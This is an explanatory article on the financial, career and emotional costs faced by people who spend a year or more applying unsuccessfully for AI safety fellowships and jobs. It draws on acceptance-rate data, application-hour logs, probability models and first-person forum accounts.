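# The personal costs of prolonged rejection for aspiring AI safety researchers

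## How people try to enter AI safety work and what they risk

AI safety is research, policy and support work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many more people apply for jobs and training places than the field's organisations accept, and some keep applying for a year or longer without getting a stable job. They can lose savings, career prospects, peace of mind and their belief in the field. Many find the field through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and much of the public discussion of their situation takes place on the EA Forum. People who have given up seldom write there, so their experience is largely missing from the discussion.

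### The work and the employers

The best-known AI safety jobs are in technical research. The people who do this research are mostly scientists and engineers at major AI companies, universities and independent nonprofits, according to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Examples of this research in 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* include evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and tends to do, and interpretability research, which studies how a system reaches its decisions, for instance by examining its internal workings.

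Governance staff work on the rules around the technology, including AI companies' safety policies, technical standards, liability law and agreements between countries. Governments employ some of them and also hire researchers, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, Żurek (2026) points out that policy work usually means living in or near Washington for American policy, or in Brussels for European policy. Some government posts also require citizenship or a security clearance.

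The field also needs generalists, who work in operations, communications, management and similar roles. Operations staff handle contracts, payroll and recruitment. Others are "fieldbuilders", who bring new people in by running training programmes, advising on careers or matching candidates with employers.

### From a first video to repeat applications

An aspirant is a person trying to enter AI safety work who does not yet have a stable post in it. An invented but ordinary example of an aspirant taking the usual route is a programmer in her twenties with a job at a software company.

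People commonly first hear about the dangers of AI through YouTube videos, podcasts, books, blogs, friends or university clubs, according to *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* (2026), a map of the whole route into the field by a trainee in a programme for generalists. They can then take an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, one of the main providers, has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, and hundreds of them now work in the field, according to *Technical AI Safety Project*, its outline of a follow-up course. These figures do not give a success rate, since some people presumably take a free online course with no plan to change jobs. Alongside the course, newcomers can study on their own, join a reading group or enter a hackathon, none of which involves a selection process.

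After that, programmes begin to select applicants. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), by a writer who has been rejected a fair number of times, sorts the options by how ready an applicant should be. It starts with self-study and reading groups, followed by structured introductory courses, programmes in which participants do a first real project under a mentor, and finally the most competitive full-time placements. The writer admits that the sorting is partly guesswork, and one reader objected to certain programmes being grouped together. That reader proposed a cruder division into part-time unpaid programmes, full-time paid ones, and a small elite tier, which is more useful to applicants who have to consider money.

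Fellowships in this field are selective, usually paid training or research placements that last weeks or months. MATS, a prominent one, scheduled its autumn 2026 fellowship in Berkeley and London for 28 September to 4 December. It offered a research mentor, $5,000 a month, housing, meals and a separate computing budget. The summer round had three selection stages. According to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied to the programme, which places roughly 120 fellows at a time.

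With odds like those, the programmer applies to several fellowships in the same season. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) records one applicant's experience of doing this. One of yeedrag's two references came from a manager at an insurance company, after a summer internship spent on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points). The other came from a professor, after research together in yeedrag's first year of university that led to a first-author conference paper. This applicant was perhaps stronger than most, but the example gives an idea of the competition a beginner may face.

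She also applies for jobs, where her short record counts against her. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior people able to supervise juniors. An organisation with nobody free to train a newcomer wants someone who can work almost alone from the start. Employers put the most trust in their own experience of working with a candidate, or in the word of a trusted colleague who has worked with them. So much hiring runs through fellowships because a mentor watches the fellow work for months and can then vouch for them. The programmer's main route to a job is therefore a placement, but the better placements expect some research experience already. MATS runs fellowships itself and has a stake in this account, and its interviews covered governance jobs less thoroughly than technical ones.

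Generalists have trouble finding a suitable placement. Żurek found few programmes for them and concluded that personal connections are probably their most promising way to get a first job.

People who get a placement or a grant usually have to apply again to carry on, because the money runs out. BlueDot Impact offers between $20,000 and $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into AI safety, and up to $20,000 for smaller projects. After its spring 2024 programme, MATS ran an extension for fellows who had their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and funding from elsewhere. It accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied.

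When the extension ends, she applies again, better qualified but still without a job. Some people repeat this cycle several times, which *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* calls "fellowship hopping". Most of them are also applying for jobs and finding them hard to get, though the term can suggest that they prefer short placements to real work.

### When rejection becomes prolonged

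Prolonged rejection means a year or more of applying for safety jobs, training places or grants without getting a stable post. Fellowships and grants don't count as stable posts because they end after a fixed period, so an applicant could win two fellowships and a grant and still be in prolonged rejection.

The one-year line is a convention. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move from other quantitative fields, sometimes in less than a year, which suggests that other capable people may need longer. A year of rejections also does not prove that someone is unsuited to the work. As Żurek observes, reviewers at programmes with thousands of applicants have little time for each one, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. Some good candidates are therefore rejected more or less by chance.

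Aspiring AI safety researchers can face years of rejection without appearing in any labour-market figure. Official statistics generally count people as unemployed when they have no work and are looking for it, but many aspirants have jobs and apply in the evenings, and others are students.

A single rejection can help an applicant. In a comment on *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, one mid-career generalist described applying to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, while employed at another grantmaker. Coefficient Giving rejected the application, but the applicant then worked through some career resources from a friend there, grew more serious about the field and eventually completed a first BlueDot course. A tenth or twentieth rejection is unlikely to have this effect, because each new attempt takes more time and the applicant has less reason to expect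 a different answer.

### Four kinds of cost

The most tangible cost is financial strain, or trouble covering ordinary living expenses because of the search. Another reader of the same overview wrote that employers with 300 to 500 applicants for a position inevitably turn away capable people, some of whom end up in other fields because they need a job. This is a general observation that isn't based on any particular person's accounts.

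How soon an aspiring researcher reaches that point depends on their runway, the number of months they can live on savings alone. If the programmer leaves her job with $24,000 saved and spends $2,000 a month, her runway is twelve months. A ten-week fellowship on MATS terms would pay her about $11,000 before tax and cover most of her living costs while it lasted. If she saved all of that money, it would extend her runway by about five months.

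Besides runway, which measures how long she can continue, she faces an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative she gives up. If her old job paid $80,000 and the fellowship is her only income that year, she has forgone about $69,000, whether or not her savings run out. Someone who stays employed doesn't have to worry about runway but still gives up evenings, holidays and perhaps a promotion that went to a colleague with more time.

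A long search can also erode career capital, the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that help a person get later jobs. After eighteen months of short safety projects, a programmer may find that her former colleagues have moved up and that ordinary employers see a gap in her CV. The loss varies greatly with what the person has learned in that time. Machine learning experience is valuable almost anywhere in the technology industry, but few employers outside AI safety would pay for a would-be fieldbuilder's knowledge of what each safety organisation does and who funds it.

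Anxiety here means persistent worry or tension, whether or not it is a medical condition. Someone with five multi-stage applications open can spend most of a year waiting to find out where they will live and whether to quit their job. The worry may continue after an acceptance, because the placement is temporary.

Disillusionment is a loss of trust, either in the field or in one's own ability to help it. An applicant who has taken every BlueDot course and keeps getting rejection letters that recommend BlueDot can come to feel "stuck at the starting gate", as *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* puts it. An unsuccessful applicant expressed distrust of the field in a comment on Żurek's review, writing that the AI industry does not actually want to fix its talent problem and cares more about Western credentials. The comment contains many other grievances, so rejection may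 have been only part of why the writer lost trust in the field.

How hard all this is on people depends partly on their timelines, meaning their estimates of when AI will transform the world. A "short" timeline means within a few years. 80,000 Hours, for instance, thinks that powerful AI systems might arrive before 2030. A year of failed applications is a small delay to someone who expects the change in thirty years, but to someone who expects it in four, it uses up a quarter of the time in which their work could matter. Short timelines also make slower routes, such as a doctorate or several years in an ordinary job, look pointless, though these are often the ones that build career capital. There is also a more practical reason to hurry, since the employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it.

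### The size of the field and of its training programmes

A 2025 analysis estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time posts, roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. Many of the staff numbers were estimates, and the analysis covered only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. 80,000 Hours thinks the total may be too low because of that restriction. It estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, though not all of them work on the danger of AI systems seeking power. Żurek looked for a newer figure in spring 2026 and found no reliable one.

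By comparison, research fellowships are expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 places in 2026. People who run training programmes made this projection, which Żurek also uses, based partly on unpublished information. It covers about twenty programmes, some part-time. Programmes for generalists and other non-researchers add around 300 places.

The 1,100 figure counts posts that existed at one moment, all of them already filled, while the 2,000 to 2,500 figure counts training places that become available over a year. One person can take two of those places in the same year, and some fellows are students who go back to their degrees afterwards. Dividing one number by the other therefore doesn't show that two trainees compete for every job.

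The proper comparison would be with the number of vacancies in a year, but there seems to be no published figure. The 2025 analysis allows a rough guess for technical work, where posts had been growing by about 21 percent a year. On a base of 600, that is about 130 new posts a year, not counting openings left by people who move on or jobs at organisations the analysis missed.

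## Acceptance rates, application hours and lost earnings

No count of vacancies has been published, so the best measure of competition is the share of applicants that each programme accepts. MATS has released the most detailed record. According to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, MATS received 2,203 applications in summer 2026 and made 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7 percent. It put another 63 people on a waiting list. Nearly two-thirds of applicants were out before any mentor reviewed them, most because a language model gave their materials a low score against a set of criteria.

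Getting in used to be much easier. MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, put the rate at about 15 percent around 2024. For summer 2025 people quote both 4 and 7 percent, and both are right: MATS took 4.3 percent of those who sent in the first form and about 7 percent of those who completed every stage. The 2026 rate falls between these two figures, so the decline may have stopped, even though completed applications reached 2,210, against 878 in the smallest of the four previous rounds, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

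Other fellowships are at least as selective. Pivotal, another research fellowship, estimates its acceptance rate at about 3.5 percent in *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* Someone replying on Pivotal's behalf guessed that rates across the field had stayed roughly level for two years because programmes had grown along with demand. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, though that figure comes from research Żurek had not yet published.

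Some employers tell applicants how selective they are. Ávila's *On failing to get EA jobs* (2024), a pseudonymous account of applying mostly for AI safety jobs and internships, gives several examples. The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had 20 places for 600 applicants, enough for 3.3 percent of them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told applicants that only 3 percent had got as far as they had, so its final acceptance rate was even lower.

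Permanent jobs can be harder to get than fellowships. According to Kidd, MATS hires about 2 percent of applicants for operations jobs. In Ball's *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025), an applicant for about 25 jobs across several EA causes found that most drew 300 to 400 candidates, and one, at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, drew more than 1,200. A staff member at 80,000 Hours replied that five hiring rounds there had each drawn between 91 and 137 applicants, though a recent round for careers advisers had drawn perhaps 500.

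These rates understate a serious applicant's chances because the totals include people who had no chance of being accepted. Another person who replied to Ball thought over 800 of the 1,200 applications were probably automated or careless. If so, a careful applicant was still competing with about 400 people for one job.

A low acceptance rate also doesn't prove that programmes turn away good people for lack of room. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have places for, and that generalist openings seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. But Kidd wrote that many of the people MATS rejected, even when it was accepting 15 percent, were very proficient researchers or engineers who could not find a better option. Both can be true, because an employer with no one free to train newcomers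 may find a proficient researcher unsuitable.

### Openings for people early in their careers

On 17 June 2026, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations. About four of them (6 percent) were accessible to people early in their careers, and 46 percent had a senior title such as director or head of department. A job counted as accessible if its title contained a word like "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if its description asked for at most two years' experience.

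The sample covers a single day and only organisations whose hiring systems publish vacancies in machine-readable form. About half of the job titles did not indicate seniority, and some of those jobs may well have been open to beginners. Only 11 of the 69 advertisements stated a minimum number of years of experience, with a median of four. AIS Hiring Snapshot argues that the count, if anything, makes entry look too easy, because organisations fill many jobs through their networks without advertising them. But most of those jobs are probably senior ones, which a beginner would not have got anyway.

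The count fits what employers told MATS about wanting people who can work alone. It also helps explain why someone can finish a good fellowship and still not find a position.

### Fellows five months after a placement

MATS followed up with the 36 fellows who stayed on for a four-month extension that ended in July 2024. About five months later, 18 of them answered a survey or gave an interview, and three (17 percent) were unemployed. MATS counted any paid position as employment, including one in a university or on another programme, so these three had no income from work. A third of the 18 were doing independent research and 22 percent were studying for doctorates. Most of those who had stated their plans wanted to join an existing safety organisation. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had aimed for a job at a leading AI company and got one.

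Three people are too few to support a general rate. If the 18 respondents were a random sample of similar fellows, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 39 percent. They may not have been a random sample. If everyone who did not reply had found work, the rate for the whole group would have been 8 percent. MATS still treated the three cases as a partial failure of its support for departing fellows, and attributed them partly to the gap between the number of safety jobs and the number of people who want them.

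Results from larger surveys of MATS alumni are more encouraging. In 2024, 78 percent of 72 respondents were working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, although that figure includes the 29 percent who were doing independent research. MATS now claims that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni work in the field. Fewer than half of the alumni answered the 2024 survey, and MATS warns that successful alumni were overrepresented among respondents to a 2025 survey. None of these surveys included the people MATS had rejected, who outnumber its fellows many times over.

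### Hours spent on applications

*After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019) is the most detailed record of the time spent applying. Its pseudonymous author listed 20 applications made in twelve months, none of which led to an offer. Only a few were for work connected with AI, and the rest were in grantmaking, research on other long-term risks and running the EA movement. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications.

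| Application | How it ended | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, research scholars programme | Rejection after second work test | 50 |
| Open Philanthropy, biosecurity grant | No grant | 40 |
| Office of the philosopher William MacAskill, chief of staff | No offer after two-day trial | 32 |
| Global Priorities Institute, head of research operations | No offer after in-person trial | 32 |
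| Open Philanthropy, research analyst | Rejection after work test | 22 |
| Effective Giving UK, researcher | No offer after interview, probably the last | 15 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, programme manager | Applicant skipped final work test | 15 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, local group specialist | Rejection after work test | 12 |
| Research assistant to the philosopher Toby Ord | Rejection after work test | 12 |
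| Future of Humanity Institute, academic project manager (two posts) | No offer after final interview | 10 each |
| Center for Health Security, research analyst | Employer hired nobody | 10 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, operations specialist | Rejection after interview | 9 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, grants evaluator | Rejection after first interview | 7 |
| LEAN, manager | Rejection after work test | 6 |
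| Veddis, researcher | Applicant skipped final trial | 6 |
| Ought, chief operating officer | Applicant withdrew over visa problems | 4 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, biosecurity postdoc | Rejection at first stage | 3 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, academic project manager | Rejection at first stage | 2 |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative, researcher | No reply | 1 |

The applications took 298 hours in total, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work. The applicant thought this would roughly double if it included the time spent finding vacancies, choosing between them and looking into visas. The applicant received some pay for the time in four of the 20 application processes.

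Half of these applications took ten hours or less, while the five longest account for 59 percent of the total hours. Applicants lose an evening if they fail at the first stage and can lose more than a week if they nearly succeed. A strong candidate who keeps coming close therefore spends far more time than a weak one with the same number of rejections.

In a comment on the post, another job-seeker shared a 2018 log of seven applications that took about 101 hours. The average of 14 to 15 hours each was almost the same as the first applicant's, but three of the seven led to offers. One offer came from the research scholars programme, whose application took the commenter 30 hours and the first applicant 50. The commenter didn't count hundreds of hours of study, considering it useful in its own right. In 2025, a recruiter at an EA organisation reported applying to 16 such organisations and spending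 more than 100 hours on the search before being hired, despite having already held four part-time jobs in the movement.

All three people chose to keep and publish these records, and two of the logs are seven or more years old. Initial application forms for fellowships now tend to be shorter. Most people finish the initial MATS form in one to two hours, according to MATS (2026), and Pivotal estimates two to four hours for its own. Twenty applications of Pivotal's length would take 40 to 80 hours if none led to a work test.

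Pivotal also published a calculator for deciding whether applying is worth the time. The user adds the money from the fellowship to a guess at the value of the contacts, experience and good done, then subtracts the income they would otherwise earn. They multiply the result by their chance of getting in, add £10 for what they learn from applying, and subtract the value of their time. In one example, a student with a 2 percent chance would give up £3,000 of part-time pay for a £7,500 stipend and £8,000 of other benefits. Two percent of the £12,500 gain is £250, and adding £10 for learning and subtracting £80 for time makes the application worth about £180. In another, a professional with a 10 percent chance and a £16,000 income to give up loses about £20 by applying for the standard stipend.

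This reasoning suits someone who is deciding on one application and would otherwise have a free evening. A discouraged applicant objected in the comments that many people already send as many applications as they have energy for, so applying somewhere with poor odds means giving up an application with better ones. The same commenter doubted that the average rate meant much for any one person, and suspected that a few applicants have a very good chance and most have almost none.

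### The chances over twenty applications

*Don't think, just apply (usually)* advises job seekers to apply for about 20 things a year. If each application has a 3 percent chance of success and the results are independent, the chance of 20 refusals in a row is 0.97^20, or 54 percent, which leaves a 46 percent chance of at least one offer.

If the strongest tenth of applicants have a 21 percent chance each time and the rest have a 1 percent chance, the average is still 3 percent, but the share of people who get at least one offer falls to about 26 percent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

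The share falls because the same number of offers goes to fewer people. If 10,000 applicants make 20 applications each, employers make about 6,000 offers whether the applicants' chances are equal or unequal. When chances are unequal, the 1,000 strong applicants receive around 4,200 of those offers, or more than four each on average, and offers after a person's first don't increase the number of people with a job. About 991 of the strong applicants get at least one offer, compared with 1,639 of the other 9,000.

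Twenty refusals are then strong evidence about which group an applicant belongs to. After that many, only about 9 of the strong applicants would still be without an offer, compared with some 7,360 of the others. An applicant's chance of being in the strong group would have fallen from one in ten to roughly one in 800.

That conclusion depends on how reliably selectors can tell the two groups apart. If reviewers rush or partly guess, they reject strong applicants more often and sometimes accept weaker ones, so the two groups' chances move closer together. The table keeps the average chance at 3 percent and changes only the gap between the groups.

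| Chance of an offer each time | People with at least one offer after 20 tries | Chance that a strong applicant gets 20 refusals | Strong applicants among people with 20 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% for the strong group, 1% for others | 26% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 12% for the strong group, 2% for others | 39% | 8% | 1.3% |
| 3% for everyone | 46% | 54% | 10% |

In the last row, selection is a lottery, so a refusal carries no information about the applicant. In the middle row, a strong applicant has a one-in-thirteen chance of failing 20 times. In a field with thousands of applicants, this would happen to many people.

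Real selection seems to lie between the extremes. MATS (2026) compared fellows' application data with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The application data explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in ratings, depending on the round, which MATS summarises as about a quarter at most. Coding test results helped to predict who was admitted but were unrelated to mentors' ratings. Only admitted applicants have mentor ratings, though, so the comparison leaves out most of the range of ability, and the screening may work better across that wider range. Mentors almost never picked final-stage applicants whom the automated scoring had placed near the bottom. Selectors can probably recognise a clearly unsuitable application but are much less reliable about people near the cut-off.

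Refusals also aren't independent. An applicant sends much the same CV and references everywhere, so one weak reference or badly described project could cause all of 20 refusals. For someone without the right to work in the United States, 20 American refusals may have a single cause unrelated to ability. In both cases the refusals are good evidence that the next similar application will fail, but poor evidence that the person could not do the job. The stage at which applicants are rejected is more informative than the number of rejections, but *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* points out that many organisations send the same letter to people who nearly got in and people who had no chance.

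Returning applicants to MATS did better than first-time applicants in summer 2026. About 26 percent of applicants had applied before, and mentors put 15.2 percent of them on their final ranked lists, compared with 6.2 percent of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* MATS attributes most of this gap to the early stages, but returning applicants still did better among people who reached the last stage of the empirical track, by 25.9 to 14.6 percent. They may have improved in the meantime or learned how to fill in the form. People who came close were probably also more inclined to reapply, while those with little chance gave up. MATS did not record how far anyone had got before, so it cannot separate these explanations, and the figures don't show that reapplying would help a typical rejected applicant.

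Ávila had 18 rejections when the post went up, most of them in the first round. Anyone using the starkest version of the model would have put Ávila in the weaker group with great confidence. Ávila then decided to widen the search after a reader suggested less competitive organisations, which may have changed the odds. By June 2024, Ávila had received about nine more rejections and three acceptances.

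### Lost earnings

A hypothetical applicant with savings of 30,000 and living costs of 2,500 a month, in any currency, could live for twelve months after quitting their job. They can't spend all of that time on AI safety applications, because finding ordinary work also takes time. If that takes three months, they have to start looking by the end of the ninth month or risk running out of money.

The cost of the search is a separate calculation. Suppose the applicant gives up a job paying 4,000 a month after tax, spends seven months on safety applications and three more finding an ordinary job, and pays 1,000 for travel and other application expenses. The search costs 41,000 in total, including 40,000 in lost pay.

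Adding the 25,000 of savings that went on rent and food in those ten months would count the same loss twice, because the applicant would have paid for these anyway, out of their salary. After ten months of searching, the applicant has 4,000 left of the original 30,000. After ten months in the old job, they would have earned 40,000, spent 25,000 and ended with 45,000. The difference is 41,000, the same as the total without the 25,000.

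Living costs belong in the total only if they are extra, such as higher rent after a move to London or San Francisco. Any income from a fellowship, grant or part-time job is subtracted. For someone who has quit, the forgone pay already includes the hours spent on applications, so pricing those hours separately would again be double counting. An applicant who keeps their job loses no salary and can price the hours instead. At 25 an hour, the 298 hours in the 2019 log come to about 7,450.

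Application expenses are usually small, but not always. The commenter who logged 101 hours also flew from Germany to a conference in San Francisco for career advice. The trip cost $1,000 to $5,000, which was 10 to 50 percent of their readily available savings.

The same economic cost can affect two people very differently, depending on their savings. The 2019 applicant, who replied to comments as "EA applicant", had enough savings that money was not a crucial concern, and at first forgot to mention pay for work tests. A person with 5,000 in the bank and the same monthly costs as in the example would run out of money in two months, which is shorter than many selection processes.

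## First-person accounts of years of applying

Savings limit how long people can keep applying, but some stop earlier for other reasons. Several have described their attempts in posts on the EA Forum or LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers publish. These posts give only the applicant's side, and the writers seldom learned why a particular employer had rejected them.

### Two early attempts to become a researcher

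One of the fullest accounts of a failed attempt to enter the field is *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), by a programmer who publishes as rmoehn. He finished a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2014 and became a research student at the university in Kagoshima, Japan, in April 2016. He ran experiments on interrupting AI systems that learn by trial and error, and spent a lot of time trying to get a job or internship at an alignment organisation. A year later he took part-time work to support himself and began writing software that he hoped would persuade the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative to hire him. In 2018 he applied to Ought, a research organisation, and improved one of its programs even after it turned him down.

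He then received nine months of funding from Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, between January 2019 and January 2020, and left his part-time job. He had decided he needed $5,000 a month. This was well below what a software developer could earn, and as a freelancer he had to pay his own social insurance and save for months without funding.

His results weren't good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and two grantmakers, the EA Foundation Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, rejected his applications. AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on research projects, accepted him for its 2020 camp in Toronto and chose his proposal for one of the teams. But he couldn't find anyone to support him during the camp, which ran from March to May.

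He could have gone back to part-time work, filled the gaps in his knowledge and tried again, but he didn't feel like it. He had spent four years doing what he thought he should do, and now wanted to do something he enjoyed. He could tell whether the software he wrote worked, but he always doubted that his research was useful. He considered spending three months on machine learning and then applying for engineering jobs in that area, but the pandemic had begun and he disliked risking his income, so he looked for an ordinary software job straight away.

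rmoehn blamed only himself. People had treated him well, he wrote, and he urged others to stay in the field. He thought he had tried to produce results and get hired before he knew enough machine learning. He also lived far from other researchers and did not want to move, for family reasons. An application could take him up to a week, which came out of the time he had for research.

A web developer who writes as Randomized, Controlled took a similar gamble and gave up much sooner. The developer told the story in a reply to *How many EAs failed in high risk, high reward projects?* (2022), mariushobbhahn's request for examples of ambitious attempts that failed. The developer quit a job in 2017 to study machine learning alone, roughly following a curriculum that Dario Amodei, later a founder of the AI company Anthropic, had set out on an 80,000 Hours podcast. Several people, including an adviser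 at 80,000 Hours, reviewed the plan beforehand.

After a year the developer had applied to Ought, OpenAI and perhaps two other safety employers, and none had made an offer. The developer was "quite burned out and demotivated", didn't feel up to interviewing even for ordinary machine learning jobs, and returned to web development. With so few applications, nearly all of the harm came from the year of study. The developer later advised someone in a similar position to apply for funding at once, protect their savings, study with other people, and go back to the job market after four to six months unless someone was excited by their progress.

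### Arriving as the field filled up

Both of those attempts began before AI safety was widely known. *I got into AI at the worst time possible*, a LessWrong post apparently from around 2024, describes entering the field just as that changed. The writer, who uses the name Prometheus, had planned since 2015 to work on AI and took a computer science degree to prepare, but wanted to earn some money and get established first. In autumn 2022, Prometheus quit a cybersecurity job and accepted a Long-Term Future Fund grant for a year of training in alignment research. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months later, and soon far more people wanted to work in the field.

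Safety organisations that rejected Prometheus usually said they had 400 to 700 applications for each job. Prometheus took this to mean a chance of 0.25 percent at best, but had sometimes reached the final interview at large AI companies, so the real odds were probably better.

Coming close to being hired made it harder for Prometheus to stop applying. Occasional temporary work for an underfunded organisation also made a permanent job always seem close. Prometheus could not tell whether persisting was sensible or would end in permanent unemployment and poverty. Returning to software and cybersecurity looked risky too, because Prometheus thought those jobs would probably disappear if AI kept improving.

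Prometheus admits that vanity had something to do with it. Part of the attraction had been working on a very important problem that almost nobody else had noticed. Now other talented people would fill any job Prometheus didn't get, so the importance of the work was no longer much of a reason to keep applying. Yet all other work seemed trivial by comparison. Prometheus no longer knew where they fit in the field, and swung between moving on and carrying on at any cost.

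In 2024, Nathan Helm-Burger, who had left a career in data science, reported that employers had been turning him down for more than three years.

### Retraining for policy and generalist work

A former software developer in Canada tried to enter AI safety through policy. The developer had a first-class philosophy degree from Oxford and about five years' experience in software, and had worried about AI since OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. By early 2023 the developer was extremely burnt out from coding and tired of feeling helpless about AI. To the developer, machine learning researchers and policymakers seemed to be talking past each other, and someone who understood both might be able to help.

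The developer enrolled in a master's programme in international affairs that had good connections with the Canadian government, paid for it with scholarships, and wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for an AI crisis. The developer also helped teach statistics, sent regular summaries of safety research to a senior public servant, and finished with a summer placement in government.

After graduating in October 2025, the developer applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, including some advertised only internally. The developer also applied to every organisation with suitable vacancies that was connected with the International AI Safety Report, a large expert review. None of these applications led to an interview.

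Jobs turned out to be scarce, and the developer had never worked in AI governance, which was the subject of a direct question on one application form. Yet people who ought to know, including government officials, kept saying how qualified the developer sounded, which remained puzzling. But an official risks nothing by encouraging someone, while an employer has to deal with the consequences of hiring the wrong person. A year after the placement ended, the developer had fallen behind on the policy literature and no longer had the energy to continue.

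In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Emily Marais, a freelance web designer and developer, describes six months of keeping her paid work but treating it "like a side project" while she looked for work in AI safety. As a volunteer, she redesigned the events page of AISafety.com, a directory of resources for people in the field, and rebuilt another organisation's website. She also took two careers calls, went to a conference in London, completed a short BlueDot course and redesigned her portfolio. Advisers kept telling her that the field needed her skills. By June 2026 she had some promising leads but no contract.

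Marais was hopeful about her own chances and more worried about other people's. As a freelancer she was used to finding work without a set path, and she doubted that most generalists could do the same. She had also heard rumours of exploitation. People who care deeply about AI safety often have to work for free before anyone will pay them, and others expect them to make sacrifices for the cause. Marais didn't object to any of these things separately, but she thought that together they made people easy to exploit.

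In *Not knowing how this ends*, a woman who left a 20-year career in aviation in September 2025 without another job to go to describes her search across several causes, including AI safety. It has brought a few encouraging signs and a steady stream of rejections. She lists possible reasons, such as missing expertise, poor networking and extremely strong competition, but can't tell which apply. She also needs experience to get into the programmes that provide it. She ends by joking that declining fuel may force an ending before she finds one herself.

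### Who can afford to wait

Many of the people who replied to Marais were in a similar position. Karen Maria Alston, another generalist trying to get in, suspected that the field was unintentionally selecting people who could afford long periods of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. Alston wrote that volunteering, public writing and constant study are reasonable ways to show commitment but are harder for experienced professionals with financial obligations. One of Alston's mentors was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need for an income.

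Marais replied that this might be partly appropriate, since the field depends on a fairly small number of donors. Someone who can't bear an uncertain search may struggle in a job whose funding could end next year. That is a fair point about temperament, but whether someone can get through a long unpaid search depends mostly on their savings. A parent with a mortgage might cope well with a one-year contract that pays a salary and still be unable to work unpaid for six months.

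Leonie W had been unemployed for 15 months and had spent more than six of them looking for an operations job with a high social impact. Leonie was determined to carry on but did not judge people who gave up, since everyone has bills to pay. VeryJerry, a full-time software engineer, volunteered for a group working on AI and animals and found it hard to contribute much after work. VeryJerry would happily have taken a large pay cut to do it full time, but wasn't willing to do the huge amount of unpaid work that seemed necessary to get a paid position.

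DW11, who worked in communications, thought people should stop saying that the field was short of generalists. DW11 argued that applicants wouldn't need to do months of free work if demand were so high. To DW11, the situation sounded more like publishing, a famously competitive industry. A hiring manager in the same discussion asked how employers could advertise specifically for highly skilled generalists, so the shortage may be real but narrower than applicants believe.

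Cathy Bogaart, who had more than 20 years of experience in communications, was less troubled. Bogaart had already worked for AI safety organisations and had not seen the demand that people kept describing. Bogaart thought that if there was no shortage, more qualified people were doing the work, which was good news for the field. An applicant who takes this view can be rejected without losing faith in the cause, though it does not ease any financial strain.

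### What ended the attempts

| Person | Length of the attempt | Income during it | Situation when writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| rmoehn | Four years | Part-time work, then nine months of funding | Leaving for software work |
| Web developer | One year | None mentioned | Back in web development |
| Prometheus | About two years | Grant, then some temporary work | Undecided |
| Former developer in Canada | About three years, mostly retraining | Scholarships and a summer placement | Giving up |
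| Marais | Six months | Freelance work | Still trying |
| Former aviation worker | Since September 2025 | None mentioned | Still trying |

rmoehn and Helm-Burger clearly went through prolonged rejection, and Prometheus probably did. The others had been applying for about a year or less. The Canadian developer had already put more than two years into retraining, however, so the one-year line can miss much of what an attempt costs.

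Most of the writers worry about money, but few describe being unable to pay for basic things. rmoehn ran out of funding and looked for a job. Leonie W mentioned bills. In another reply to mariushobbhahn, a developer called sergia described the worst outcome, unemployment and homelessness after internships at Google and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Sergia had worked alone on making recommendation systems such as YouTube's safer, and had burned out. Sergia does not blame rejected applications for the homelessness, so the account is poor evidence of what a long job search does, but it does show that people with prestigious records can still face severe hardship.

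Lasting damage to a career is rare in these accounts. rmoehn found a software job that he considered high-impact, and the web developer had reached a senior position by 2022. In late 2022 a former aspirant commenting on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* was glad to have a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning. All three had technical skills that ordinary employers wanted, and the web developer warned that the economy had been very different in 2017. Prometheus was much less confident of being able to go back. The commenters on Marais's post worked mostly in communications, operations and design, and none of them described returning to an old career after giving up. These accounts therefore don't show how easily a generalist recovers.

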